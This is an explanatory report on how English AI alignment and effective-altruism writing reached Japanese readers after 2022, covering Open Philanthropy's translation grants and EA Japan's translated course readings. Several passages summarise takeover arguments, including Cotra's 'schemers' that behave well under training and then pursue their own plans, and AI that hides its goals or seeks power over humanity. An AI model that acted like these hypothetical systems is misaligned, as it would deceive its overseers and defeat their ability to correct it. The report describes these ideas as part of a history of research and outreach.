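# Japanese translation of AI alignment writing after 2022

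## English-language alignment writing and its Japanese readers before 2023

AI alignment research developed in English, and much of its early literature appeared on websites. Since 2022, a few nonprofits, volunteers and researchers, some with American funding, have translated some of this writing into Japanese or explained it to Japanese audiences in talks, courses and study groups. The texts they chose reflected definite views about which dangers from AI matter most. By 2022, Japan had been discussing AI governance for seven years, mostly focusing on other dangers.

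### Alignment and existential risk

Daniel Eth, in an introduction for the course provider BlueDot, describes AI alignment as research that lets designers control advanced AI systems or guide them towards the intended goals. This is difficult because engineers train a neural network on examples and rewards, rather than writing its goals by hand, and then judge it by its behaviour. A network that behaves well in training may have picked up a goal that only resembles the intended one. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares the problem to that of a child who has inherited a company and must choose an adult to run it, with no good way of telling the honest candidates from those who merely interview well.

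*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three uses of the word "alignment". In the most everyday use, a system is aligned if it reliably does the task its user sets, so a chatbot that invents facts is misaligned. A social use concerns effects on the public, so a recommender system that maximises clicks as its owners wished is still misaligned if it polarises its audience. The third use concerns takeover, the possibility that future systems far more capable than people will pursue objectives of their own and conceal them until nobody can interfere. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016 and to writers worried about takeover; universities and companies later adopted it and broadened its meaning. They also argue that the aims can conflict. Reducing a model's fabrications is clearly progress for someone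 who wants reliable tools, but someone who fears takeover may see only a more competent system that is no easier to control. A Japanese reader who meets the loanword アライメント (*arainmento*) therefore has to work out which use the writer means.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argues that people will probably soon build AIs far smarter than themselves, and that this looks extremely dangerous because intelligence can in principle serve any goal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds two reasons why the problem is hard. Greater intelligence does not bring good goals with it, and trial and error won't work because a failure with a sufficiently powerful system would leave nobody able to try again. People who accept this reasoning see alignment research as a way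 to prevent a catastrophe, but others can work on making language models follow instructions without accepting any of it.

### Why the arguments appeared on forums

Much of the early debate took place on three websites. LessWrong publishes long essays on reasoning and, increasingly, on AI, which readers comment and vote on. The AI Alignment Forum is its sister site for technical researchers. The Effective Altruism Forum, or EA Forum, is for the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of the movement's members treat AI risk as a priority. "Forum writing" here means essays and research notes on these three sites. Blogs also published such writing, including *Cold Takes*, where Cotra's essay appeared as a guest post.

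This habit came partly from the subject. The arguments concerned machines that did not yet exist, so their authors had few experiments to report, and reviewers at machine learning conferences mostly want experiments. Many authors also worked at small nonprofits, where journal articles counted for less than they do at universities, and a forum post drew criticism within hours. Conference publication was slower. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* appeared on the EA Forum in 2022 as a short introduction for people who already knew machine learning. A paper with the same title passed peer review at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, in 2024, and by then it could include a review of emerging evidence. A researcher in Tokyo who followed only the conferences would have come across the argument two years late.

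Forum posts also lack the people who normally arrange translations. A book's publisher can sell the Japanese rights, and the Japanese publisher who buys them then has a reason to hire a translator and find readers. Nobody earns money from a Japanese version of a blog post, so someone has to do the work unpaid or find a donor. The US funder Open Philanthropy was one such donor from 2022. The posts are also hard to translate individually because they rely on one another. Cotra, for example, begins by referring to earlier pieces on the same blog and to "PASTA", an acronym coined there for a kind of advanced AI. Even an accurate translation of one post can leave readers without the dozen others that the author assumed they knew.

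### What Japanese readers could find by 2022

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a Japanese version of its open letter on research priorities on its website on 31 October 2017. The site also had versions in Chinese, German and Russian. *AI Open Letter Japanese* (2017) gives the number of signatories as 8,000. It calls for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and one sentence states the central idea of alignment, that AI systems must do what we want them to do. But it does not use the word アライメント (alignment) or mention extinction. The signatories mention the possible end of disease and poverty, and refer to the dangers only as potential disadvantages to avoid. Japanese readers of the letter would have learned the aim of alignment research without the argument that failure might be fatal.

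Printed books could reach Japan through ordinary publishers, so the gap was mainly in online writing. It remained in about March 2023, when a LessWrong member asked how to spread the subject in Japan, in the thread *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*. One commenter recommended an introductory post on AI risk and a post of lessons for people who explain AI safety to researchers, and apologised that both were in English.

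Forum writing had readers in Japan before anyone translated it. In 2018 the organisers of *Welcome to Rationality and Friendly AI in Tokyo (仮)* (仮 marks the name as provisional) invited people to meet from that autumn to discuss LessWrong-style rationality, cognitive science and AI alignment. They wanted both foreign residents and locals, but they wrote the invitation in English, so it probably attracted mostly people who could already read the original essays. Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of the study group AI Safety Tokyo, says AI safety gatherings in Japan began in 2018 and were much less regular before 2023. Another discussion group with roots in the same online community has met monthly in Tokyo since mid-2021.

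These circles must have been small. Blaine William Rogers, the founder of AI Safety Tokyo, later wrote that when he started the group he knew of nobody else in Japan inclined to work on AI safety. But he said he had done only "some light research", and he was writing an appeal for funds, so his remark is better evidence that interested people were scattered than that they were few. At least one Japanese scientist had been writing about the long-term future of AI for years. In 2018, Koichi Takahashi, a computational biologist at the research institute RIKEN, published a paper on scenarios for future machine intelligence.

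Japan had officials, academics and documents devoted to AI governance well before the translators began. Takahashi (2024) summarizes Japan's own debate in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, a talk at an international conference, and dates it from 2015, when academics formed initiatives such as the "AI & Society" meetings. In 2017 the Ministry of Internal Affairs drafted guidelines on AI research and development for international discussion, and Takahashi was among the experts involved. The "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" followed in 2019 and still head the list of national principles and strategies in J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

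Takahashi judged that the main focus in Japan had been on immediate risks. The slides list bias, harmful content, copyright, privacy, hallucination, fake news and environmental impact, and contrast these with the concerns that other countries had added: autonomous weapons, biological and cyber attacks, state surveillance and uncontrollable AI. Takahashi found that long-term risks received relatively little attention in Japan and that Japanese researchers had only a minor presence in alignment.

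This account needs some discounting because Takahashi chairs an organisation set up to fill the gap, and because several items on the list, especially hallucination, became public worries only with the chatbots of late 2022. The slides therefore describe the debate as it looked in 2024 and do not measure what people discussed in 2016. The general picture is still plausible, since it fits the wording of the 2017 letter and Koskinen's remark in 2026 that existential risks from AI were almost unheard of among Japanese politicians and the public.

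### The organisations and their dates

Five organisations recur in this history. EA Japan, the Japanese effective altruism group, posted most of the translations. Its founding year is uncertain. AI Safety Tokyo's *自己紹介* ("self-introduction") names Luis Costigan as the founder. *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem*, a survey of the region from late 2023, still calls EA Japan a "nascent community", with about seven active core members. The earliest dated activity in that survey is a student conference in March 2023.

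Araya and Conjecture, a foreign AI safety company, hosted the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in March 2023, according to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*. Araya works on AI and neuroscience, and its chief executive is Ryota Kanai.

AI Safety Tokyo is a study group that meets in English. Its self-introduction gives January 2023 as the founding date, but on the EA Forum the group describes monthly social events and weekly discussions "since 2022". January 2023 is the better date, because Koskinen also gives it and Rogers places the March 2023 conference three months after the group started. The earlier year may count informal socials held before the study group began.

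AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) is a nonprofit of researchers that works mainly in Japanese, with Takahashi as chair and Kanai as co-founder. It was most likely founded in 2023, though the sources conflict. Takahashi's slides include the words "established Sep. 2024", but the talk took place on 30 June 2024, and the same slides report webinars, study groups and about 100 active members. Rogers, writing before April 2024, already called ALIGN a new organisation that had followed from the March 2023 conference, so it must have been active by early 2024. The reference list of *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth* (2025) also dates ALIGN's website to 2023.

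September 2024 could be a misprint for September 2023, or it could refer to a formal launch. The slides announce a "flagship event" for 9 September 2024, and a later comment in the LessWrong thread, from about that time, mentions a symposium the day before to celebrate ALIGN's establishment. A formal launch explains more of the evidence, but neither explanation is confirmed.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is the government's body for evaluating the safety of AI systems and developing standards. According to J-AISI (2026), the institute was founded in February 2024. OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026) places it within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency.

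### Translation, adaptation and evidence of influence

A translation here means a Japanese version that follows an English text from start to finish, whether a person or a machine made it. One example is the Japanese version of Cotra's essay of 21 September 2021. According to the EA Forum's index of posts, *Effective altruism in Japanese*, EA Japan posted it on 16 August 2023 as モダンな深層学習でAIアライメントが困難になるかもしれないわけ, a close translation of the English title.

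An adaptation is a Japanese talk, course or article that explains English material with its own selection, order and examples. One example is *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New horizons in AI alignment"; Hayashi, 2025), a talk by Yusuke Hayashi, one of ALIGN's directors. Hayashi begins by saying that Japan is not even on the track in the race to build human-level AI. The talk then reviews singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning in models whose parameters are not uniquely determined by the data. Much of this exposition comes from 2023 LessWrong posts, which Hayashi uses for his own purpose. The talk ends with collective predictive coding, a theory by Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University about how groups come to share symbols and beliefs.

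It is harder to tell whether any of this influenced Japanese research. The first evidence to look for is readership, since a text that nobody read could not have had any influence, but public readership figures are poor. The Japanese version of Cotra's essay has two points and no comments on the EA Forum, but points are votes by forum members and don't count people who found the essay through a search engine and read it without voting.

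People who entered the field are better evidence, if someone can connect their move to something they read or attended. Rogers, the organiser of AI Safety Tokyo, counts at least four mid-career academics and professionals whom the group drew into the field in its first year. This claim makes that connection, but it is the organiser's own, and the group worked in English.

Citations are evidence that others can check, but they can be misleading about translation. Hayashi's slides cite LessWrong posts at their English addresses. The citations show that forum writing reached a Japanese researcher, but give no sign that a Japanese version was involved.

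The strongest evidence of influence would be a scientist who changed research topics after reading a translated or adapted text. Crediting the text would require knowing what the scientist worked on before, when they read it, and whether they would have changed topics anyway. The last is especially hard to establish for 2023. Rogers concedes that the sudden success of large language models made safety a global priority that year, just as the translations were appearing. A researcher in Tokyo who took up alignment then may have read EA Japan's version of Cotra, the English original, or only newspaper coverage.

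## Open Philanthropy's funding for translators, 2022 to 2025

In August 2022 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, advertised for translators. In *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, Rose and Waldmann (2022), who both worked for the funder, listed thirteen languages they hoped to fund, including Japanese, and said they were open to most others with over five million speakers. Eli Rose's team worked to increase the number of people well placed to work on global catastrophic risks, so the translations were a means of recruitment. The call covered AI alongside effective altruism, biosecurity, rationality and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

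### What the programme paid for

Applicants could propose translating anything free on the web, including blog posts, forum writing, podcasts and videos. Rose and Waldmann left out books because a translator cannot start without the publisher's involvement, though they thought book translations might be very valuable.

Open Philanthropy gave twelve examples of priority material. Three were plainly about AI: the curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals (a course on alignment), a companion curriculum on AI governance, and Robert Miles's YouTube videos on AI safety. A fourth, *The Most Important Century*, is a blog series arguing that advanced AI could make this century decisive for humanity. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, was then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives. Most of the other eight introduced effective altruism or its philosophical background, such as Peter Singer's essay on famine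 and Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste".

Rose and Waldmann chose the examples partly by track record, favouring pieces that had drawn a lot of attention and that many respondents to "our survey" credited with influencing them. This was probably the survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020, which about 200 people answered. The funder and its advisers mostly invited people they already knew and thought likely to have unusually valuable careers. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of fifteen top-ranked universities. The three authors whose work had most consistently influenced respondents were Bostrom, Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on rationality were also among the twelve examples. Rose warned that most of the influence dated from 2015 to 2018 and that the survey recorded mainly success stories, since anyone the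 same texts had put off entirely would not have been invited.

Successful applicants could translate the material themselves or supervise professionals. A supervisor would find several translators, try each on a few tasks, keep the good ones and check their work. Rose recommended supervising because one person could review several translators' work. The supervisor needed to recognise a good translation and understand effective altruism well, but the translators did not need to know anything about the movement. Open Philanthropy paid everyone by the hour, at what it judged to be the market rate for good freelancers in each language.

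### The translator as a small copy of the author

The call asks applicants to picture themselves as a "miniature copy of the author". Its example is "On Caring", an essay by Nate Soares that had no French version as far as Rose knew. Soares spent some hours writing it, people read it, and some of them presumably did some good as a result. A French version would also have readers, though probably fewer, so it would have a fraction of the original's effect. The translator would have achieved this without being able to write the essay.

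Rose and Waldmann thought translation was more worthwhile than it looks, partly because translating a good essay is easier than writing one. A translator can also pick the best of ten or a hundred essays after seeing which succeeded, whereas an author can't know in advance. They added that each reader is more valuable to reach when a language has little similar material, because that reader was less likely to find the idea elsewhere.

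The case then depends on the size of the fraction, which they did not estimate. They admitted that translations still have to be distributed, and that readers who don't speak English have trouble joining the movement because the jobs and events are mostly elsewhere. For Japanese, this second weakness largely offsets the scarcity argument. A language with few texts on AI risk usually has few organisations working on it too, so readers whom nobody else would have reached also have few ways to get involved.

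In the comments, Paul Lang asked for evidence that translations reach people, since German graduates under 35 seemed to read English well. His objection is probably weaker for the Japanese public, but it is strong for Japanese machine learning researchers, who already read papers in English as part of their work.

Another commenter, Javier Prieto, proposed that Open Philanthropy pick some languages at random, delay their funding by a year or two, and compare the results. Rose declined because the drawbacks of a delay would be too great, and because there were too few languages, with too many other differences between them, for the comparison to be informative. That was reasonable for a funder that wanted to move quickly, but it means the programme left no comparison that could now show what the Japanese translations changed.

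### The Portuguese pilot

Before the call, Open Philanthropy had compared professional translators from outside effective altruism with bilingual members of the movement, both working in Portuguese. Guille Costa, an intern, supervised a few of each and graded their translations without knowing who had produced which. The best work from each group was about equally good on average. Rose and Waldmann said that a small sample with a single judge "doesn't constitute much evidence".

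The finding has further limitations. Costa had supervised the people whose work he graded and may have recognised some of it. The finding also concerns the best translations from each group, so it is useful to a supervisor who can test many candidates and reject most of them, but it is little evidence about the ordinary applicant. Portuguese is also much closer to English than Japanese is, in both grammar and philosophical vocabulary.

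Joseph Lemien, commenting on the call, thought the funder should ask for translators, since being bilingual doesn't make someone a translator. Rose replied that judging a translation and producing one are separate skills, and that the texts had to convey the ideas accurately but didn't need to read like literature. Accuracy may be the harder part. Samin, who was working on Russian versions, reported that Google Translate made fewer mistakes than 80% of the translators who had sent in a test piece, and that most readers failed to notice serious errors if the prose was smooth. The Russian project eventually hired two people from the effective altruism and LessWrong communities. If Japanese was similar, accuracy depended heavily on whoever checked the drafts, and in 2022 there can't have been many people in Japan who knew both the alignment literature and how to translate.

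### Todd's case for waiting

Four years earlier, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had advised against almost all of this. *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018) drew on a year of research into the movement's prospects in China. Because of an early message, many people still thought 80,000 Hours mainly urged readers to earn money and give it away, however often the organisation denied this. Todd called this persistence "lock-in" and expected it in any language where the first publicity was wrong.

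Errors were also likely. The first Chinese name for effective altruism suggested great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology, and one candidate for "existential risk" resembled the title of a computer game. The English books were out of date, so translating them would spread views that the movement had dropped. Todd also thought one deeply involved person was worth more than hundreds who had only heard of the ideas. Todd advised starting with conversations, building a local community of around a hundred people, and only then preparing written material and testing it on them. Todd would wait longer for more culturally distant languages, and longest for Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

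David Moss objected that most of these were arguments against mass publicity, and that small groups also need something to read. Todd answered that, in practice, translators publish their translations widely. A commenter with experience of the movement in Germany and Switzerland agreed with Todd, because reporters there kept returning to charitable donations and Singer's views on infanticide.

In a new comment in January 2022, Todd favoured expansion more than before and named China, Russia and the Arabic-speaking countries as the high-stakes cases, without mentioning Japan. Todd still preferred to assemble a capable team of native speakers first and then invest heavily.

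Rose and Waldmann cited the comment and responded to the original post. They agreed that some languages required political caution, but placed Japanese, French and Spanish among those where the political situation was less delicate. They also agreed that translations should be good and accompanied by in-person outreach, but denied that either was a reason to keep waiting.

They were surely right about politics, since a Japanese essay about AI risk is unlikely to attract a censor. But Todd had listed Japanese because of cultural distance, which the reply does not address. In the funder's own survey, when Rose counted personal contact as a separate influence, particular people received about 30% of the credit and pieces of writing about 15%. This favours Todd's order of work, though it is a single measure from a small sample, and someone who recommends an essay in conversation needs an essay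 to recommend. EA Japan had about seven core members in late 2023, far short of a hundred, so Open Philanthropy was paying for Japanese texts well before the 2018 advice would have allowed it.

### The Japanese grants

On 21 March 2023, seven months after the call, Rose and Waldmann added a note saying that they were particularly keen on Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese because these languages had drawn comparatively few applications. The next day they raised the minimum commitment from five hours a week to twenty because they wanted larger projects. This must have excluded most people in Japan with a full-time job. The number of people who applied after the note is unknown.

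The part-time grants ended on 7 November 2023 because, Waldmann explained, the team lacked the capacity to run them. The team had made around 40 grants worth about $950,000 in total, or roughly $24,000 each. Open Philanthropy then sought people who would work on translation full-time for at least half a year, set up an organisation and hire contractors, rather than people who mainly wished to translate. Individual translators had to seek funding elsewhere. On Manifund, a website where people seek money for projects, Luan Rafael Marques de Oliveira asked for funding for a Portuguese version of BlueDot's alignment course, and later reported having completed about 85% of it with existing funding.

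Open Philanthropy put its total funding for translation across all languages at $1,545,047 in March 2024 and about $1,766,000 in April 2025. Both times, it listed EA Japan among the recipients, along with unnamed individuals translating into Japanese and a dozen other languages.

Open Philanthropy has not published the Japanese share. If EA Japan and one individual each received a grant of average size, their total would be under $50,000, but grants to organisations may have been much larger, and there may have been several individuals. The rise of about $221,000 between the two dates cannot be used to estimate the Japanese share either, because the only recipient new to the list in 2025 was a Vietnamese group, and existing recipients may also have received more.

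The date of EA Japan's grant is also missing. The group was posting translations by July 2023, according to the EA Forum index, which would fit a grant earlier that year, but volunteers could have produced those first translations.

Open Philanthropy later funded at least one much bigger operation, Tlön. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, records $653,072 for Tlön to translate and distribute material on AI safety, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism, more than two-thirds of the combined cost of the 40 or so part-time grants. Tlön is not on the April 2025 list of recipients, so its grant is probably in addition to the $1,766,000. Its director, Pablo Stafforini, lives in Buenos Aires. A copy of Tlön's home page on an unrelated domain offers a collection of core effective altruism texts in five languages, including Japanese. The copy is weak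 evidence, and it does not show who translated the Japanese texts or who paid for them.

### Who chose what Japanese readers saw

Rose and Waldmann told applicants that the funder, based in California, would probably suggest particular pieces and then offer to fund work on them. The translator could presumably bargain, and according to the call, a text's absence from the examples did not count against it. But a translator who needs the grant has some reason to accept the suggestions. These were based on what had impressed a couple of hundred people, most of them from elite universities, some years earlier, and nobody had asked which of these essays a Japanese engineer or official would find convincing.

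Rose also set up a shared spreadsheet so that translators would not duplicate each other's work. It has a row for each text and a column for each language, including Japanese, and many other people added to it. Rose included eleven rows on AI, among them the alignment curriculum, Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" and summaries of Yudkowsky's arguments with Ngo and Paul Christiano. Many more rows cover effective altruism and career advice. The spreadsheet is designed to show which English texts have not yet been translated into each language, so it has no natural place for original Japanese writing, such as an essay for Japanese readers or a reply to Yudkowsky.

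Open Philanthropy's approach differed from Todd's mainly in that it paid for translations, while Todd wanted what this report calls adaptations. In 2018 he had asked readers to imagine a Chinese William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, and to consider what such a person would have written. A translation protects the author's argument from a careless intermediary, but it also keeps the author's examples and sense of what needs arguing, including the assumption that the reader already shares the author's worries.

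It is less clear how far the funder's preferences determined EA Japan's choices. The group later posted parts of the 80,000 Hours career guide, one of the funder's priorities, and Cotra's essay, from the same blog as *The Most Important Century*. These choices seem to reflect the funder's list, but the texts were also among the best known in the movement, and a Japanese member choosing freely could easily have picked them. The terms of EA Japan's grant would settle the question, but Open Philanthropy has not published them.

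## EA Japan's translated readings, 2023 and 2024

EA Japan took most of its AI texts from an English introductory course on effective altruism. The EA Forum index lists 93 posts by the group, 74 of them from July and August 2023. Sorted by date, their titles follow the units of the course, in which AI is the sixth of eight topics. The course's compilers chose the AI texts for newcomers to a movement that also works on poverty, animal welfare and pandemics.

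Eight of the 93 posts, or 9%, are mainly about AI. The table sorts the posts by title and puts each under one subject.

| Subject | Posts |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism in general, choosing causes, course pages | 24 |
| Careers | 17 |
| Poverty and health | 11 |
| Existential risk and the long-term future | 11 |
| Reasoning and forecasting | 10 |
| Animals and the scope of moral concern | 9 |
| AI | 8 |
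| Biosecurity | 3 |

Some posts could fit in a different category. A career review for AI safety researchers is counted under AI, while an essay on "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) and a book chapter on future dangers are counted under existential risk, although both discuss AI. Moving those two to AI would raise its share to 11%. The careers figure is one too high because EA Japan posted the same chapter of a career guide twice. On any reasonable sorting, AI gets about as much space as animals and rather less than poverty and health.

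### A course in Japanese

The course is the EA Handbook, an online reader from the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. Effective Altruism Virtual Programs (2023) taught an eight-week introductory course online from 10 April that year. It also offered a more demanding "In-Depth" course and a reading group for *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk.

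EA Japan began uploading in earnest in mid-July with essays on why large numbers fail to move people and how to make rough estimates. Posts on the differences between charities came next, then posts on radical empathy from 26 July, "Our final century?" on 4 August and the long-term future on 14 August. The AI unit, "Smarter than us", began on 16 August, followed by "What do you think?" on 18 August and "Putting it into practice" on 21 August.

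The Japanese posts follow the order of an older English version of the EA Handbook, where *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2020) appears in unit 6, between the unit's introduction and Cotra's essay on alignment. EA Japan posted all three translations within about three minutes, so the dates are upload dates, and the translations may be weeks or months older.

Five of the posts are exercises. In the Japanese version of the EA Handbook's *Exercise for 'Differences in Impact'*, participants spend 20 minutes estimating their future income and working out what a tenth of it would achieve at each of three charities. They then have 10 minutes to choose one charity to receive $1,000. The timings are meant for a class or for someone taking the course alone. The translation stays close to the English, keeping the sum in dollars even though a yen figure would have been easier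 for participants.

The note above chapter 2 of *The Precipice* is better evidence. In it, EA Japan says it translated the chapter, with the author's special permission, as part of the Japanese teaching materials for "Introduction to Effective Altruism".

On 22 August, EA Japan also posted a page called EAプログラム上級編 ("EA programme, advanced level"), and two days later it added pages for weeks 1, 2, 3 and 8. Their subjects, such as what participants value and how they form beliefs, would suit the In-Depth course. The index has no pages for weeks 4 to 7, which EA Japan may have kept elsewhere or never finished.

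The 80,000 Hours career guide came a year later, in three batches on 8, 10 and 29 July 2024. Its introduction, twelve parts and closing chapter make up 15 posts, including the duplicate.

The handbook explains EA Japan's choices better than its funder's list of priority texts does, though the two overlap. Nate Soares's "On Caring", the funder's example of an essay worth translating, appeared in Japanese on 15 July 2023, in the opening unit of the course. Forum essays depend on one another, and translating a whole course also partly solved that problem. A Japanese reader of Cotra could read another translated essay from the same blog the next day. But no title in the index matches the post that introduced "PASTA", an acronym Cotra uses near the start.

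### The eight AI texts

Six of the eight have clear English originals. *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (Piper, 2018) is an explanatory article from the American news site Vox. Cotra's essay and Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* both come from Karnofsky's blog, *Cold Takes*. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) is an EA Forum post about who was working on AI policy and how. Todd's *AI Safety researcher career review* (2021) and Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) are from 80,000 Hours. Hilton's article was then the organisation's longest account of any problem. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography dates it to 25 August 2022 and lists Todd as the author, but Hilton's announcement describes it as mainly Hilton's work.

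The remaining two are harder to identify. スマーター・ザン・アス is the English phrase "Smarter Than Us" written in Japanese script. Stuart Armstrong published a short book with that title in 2014, but the post is more likely a translation of the introduction to the handbook's AI unit, which had the same name and came just before Piper's article.

4つの前提となる主張 ("Four background claims") is the only AI text among the 2024 translations. The EA Forum lists it on its page for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it is almost certainly a translation of "Four Background Claims", an essay Soares wrote for MIRI's blog in July 2015.

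| English text | Original date | Japanese post | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Four Background Claims" (probably Soares) | July 2015 | 5 July 2024 | about 9 years |
| Piper, on taking AI seriously | 21 December 2018 | 16 August 2023 | 4 years 8 months |
| Karnofsky, on AI timelines | September 2021 | 17 August 2023 | 1 year 11 months |
| Cotra, on alignment and deep learning | 21 September 2021 | 16 August 2023 | 1 year 11 months |
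| Todd, career review | 23 November 2021 | 17 August 2023 | 1 year 9 months |
| Clarke, on AI governance | 18 January 2022 | 17 August 2023 | 1 year 7 months |
| Hilton, on preventing a catastrophe | 25 August 2022 | 17 August 2023 | 1 year |
| "Smarter Than Us" (probably the unit introduction) | uncertain | 16 August 2023 | uncertain |

The translators probably caused little of this delay. An essay had to become well known before the handbook's editors would include it, and only then could EA Japan translate it as part of the course. Piper's article was already more than three years old when Open Philanthropy advertised for translators. The two-year delay mattered more than it would for introductory reading in most fields, because ChatGPT was released during that time, in November 2022.

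### The argument in the readings

A participant who took the units in order would have read about existential risk before AI. Ord's existential catastrophes include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent worldwide totalitarian state. The Japanese version calls the risk of such an event 存亡リスク (*sonbō risuku*), from a word that means survival or ruin. The term is a reasonable choice because it is short and doesn't limit the idea to extinction.

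Ord gives several reasons why preventing these catastrophes is important. The main one is that an enormous number of people may live in the future, but he also argues that people alive today owe something to the earlier generations whose work they inherited. He then explains why governments neglect the problem. Safety from extinction benefits everyone in the world, so a country with 1% of the world's population receives only 1% of the benefit of what it spends. A government that cares only about its own citizens will therefore undervalue the work by a factor of 100.

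Ord, writing in Britain, uses Britain as the example and adds figures of one fiftieth for Russia, one twentieth for the United States and one fifth for China. The figure for Japan would be roughly one sixty-fifth. A Japanese lecturer would surely have included it, but a translator who keeps to the text would not add it.

Piper introduces AI through nine questions a sceptical newspaper reader might ask. She begins with warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk and tries to show that research supports them. AI systems had already overtaken people at certain games and were improving at translation and image generation. They also found solutions their designers had not expected. If such a system became good at designing AI, it could help build a better one, which could do the same again, and people might have little time to correct a mistake.

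Cotra's essay sorts the candidates to run the child's company into "saints", who want to help, "sycophants", who do whatever earns approval in the short term, and "schemers", who behave well until they can pursue their own plans. Training by reward could produce any of the three, because all of them would score well while the trainers were watching. The essay also discusses how hard the problem is likely to be, and presents this as a question on which informed people disagree.

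In this essay, Karnofsky estimates the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He accepts that experts have reached no firm consensus, which he attributes partly to the lack of an established field devoted to such forecasts.

Hilton puts these pieces together for people who have spent some time on the 80,000 Hours website but don't know effective altruism. According to *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, the central fear is that advanced AI will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. AI could also strengthen totalitarian governments and help people make dangerous technologies. Very few people work on these risks, and 80,000 Hours considers this a reason to join them.

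Clarke describes several kinds of work in AI policy. Strategy researchers try to identify worthwhile goals, such as developments that would make a good outcome more likely, and tactics researchers plan how to reach them. Others turn the plans into proposals, press governments or companies to adopt them, and carry them out. One proposal is to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. Clarke guessed that about 60 researchers worldwide worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term.

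The 2015 essay on MIRI's four claims would have added little in 2024, because a participant in the course had already encountered all four. The claims are that people have a general ability to solve problems, that AI could far exceed that ability, that such AI would determine the future, and that it would not be beneficial by default.

The readings begin with the value of the future and end with the choice of a career. The step from a network that learns the wrong goal to one that takes over the world needs the most support, but the readings support it mainly with analogy and reasoning. This was hard to avoid in 2021, because researchers had little direct evidence of such behaviour. By August 2023, a Japanese reader could reasonably have asked what evidence the newest language models provided.

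### Missing texts

All of the dated originals predate ChatGPT, so none covers it. A Japanese student in August 2023 had probably used a chatbot and seen it invent facts, but would have read about systems that play games and generate images. The titles don't suggest that EA Japan added material connecting these examples to chatbots.

The set also contains no technical papers. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* would have been an obvious candidate. It was first submitted on 30 August 2022, five days after Hilton's profile, and revised on 1 September 2023, two weeks after EA Japan posted the AI unit. Machine learning researchers could read it in English, so the omission mattered little to them. It mattered more to students, who couldn't tell from the Japanese readings that the argument had also been written up for specialists.

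The AI unit also has no criticism of the case for AI risk, although EA Japan translated criticism on other subjects. The readings on the long-term future include 私がおそらく長期主義者でない理由 ("Why I am probably not a longtermist") and an essay by someone who finds longtermism difficult. The Japanese readings include Holden Karnofsky's AI forecast without any objections to it, although suitable texts existed. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, for example, sets out to criticise both his claims and the way his essay communicated them.

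None of the identified authors is Japanese, because EA Japan translated an English handbook. As a result, the readings left out the people in Japan who had been thinking about related questions, such as Takahashi.

The English course has since changed. Its sixth unit is now *Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)* and includes a paper called "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a 2023 Our World in Data article on timelines, and *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026). Piper's article is still included, although two learners commented under the EA Handbook's link in July 2025 that they could not finish it without a Vox subscription. The Japanese index has no AI posts later than July 2024, and EA Japan seems to have translated the AI unit only once.

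### The career review, from 2021 to 2023

The problem of age and distance is clearest in Todd's career review, because its advice depends on particular employers. It recommends technical AI safety research as possibly the best career for readers suited to it, and calls its own research "medium-depth". According to the review, the field had plenty of money and mainly needed people who could use it.

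The review names research centres in Montreal, Oxford, Berkeley, London and San Francisco. Its list of recommended organisations has ten entries:

- AI Safety Support
- the Alignment Research Center (ARC)
- Anthropic
- the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence
- the Center on Long-Term Risk
- DeepMind
- the Future of Humanity Institute
- MIRI
- OpenAI
- Redwood Research

Several of these organisations changed soon after the translation appeared, and one had already changed. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023, but the Japanese text of that August still describes them as separate. ARC's evaluation team became an independent organisation, METR, later that year. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, so the review's description of it as an employer was out of date.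 The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. The next month OpenAI disbanded its team working on controlling superhuman AI.

Todd could not have foreseen any of this in 2021. The English version was on a website whose staff could replace it. In *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, 80,000 Hours now asks for people with "diverse skills and experiences" and reports having helped over 1,000 people move into such work, compared with just over 100 in the earlier review. A Japanese reader who relied on the translation would still have believed that the field mostly needed machine learning researchers and engineers.

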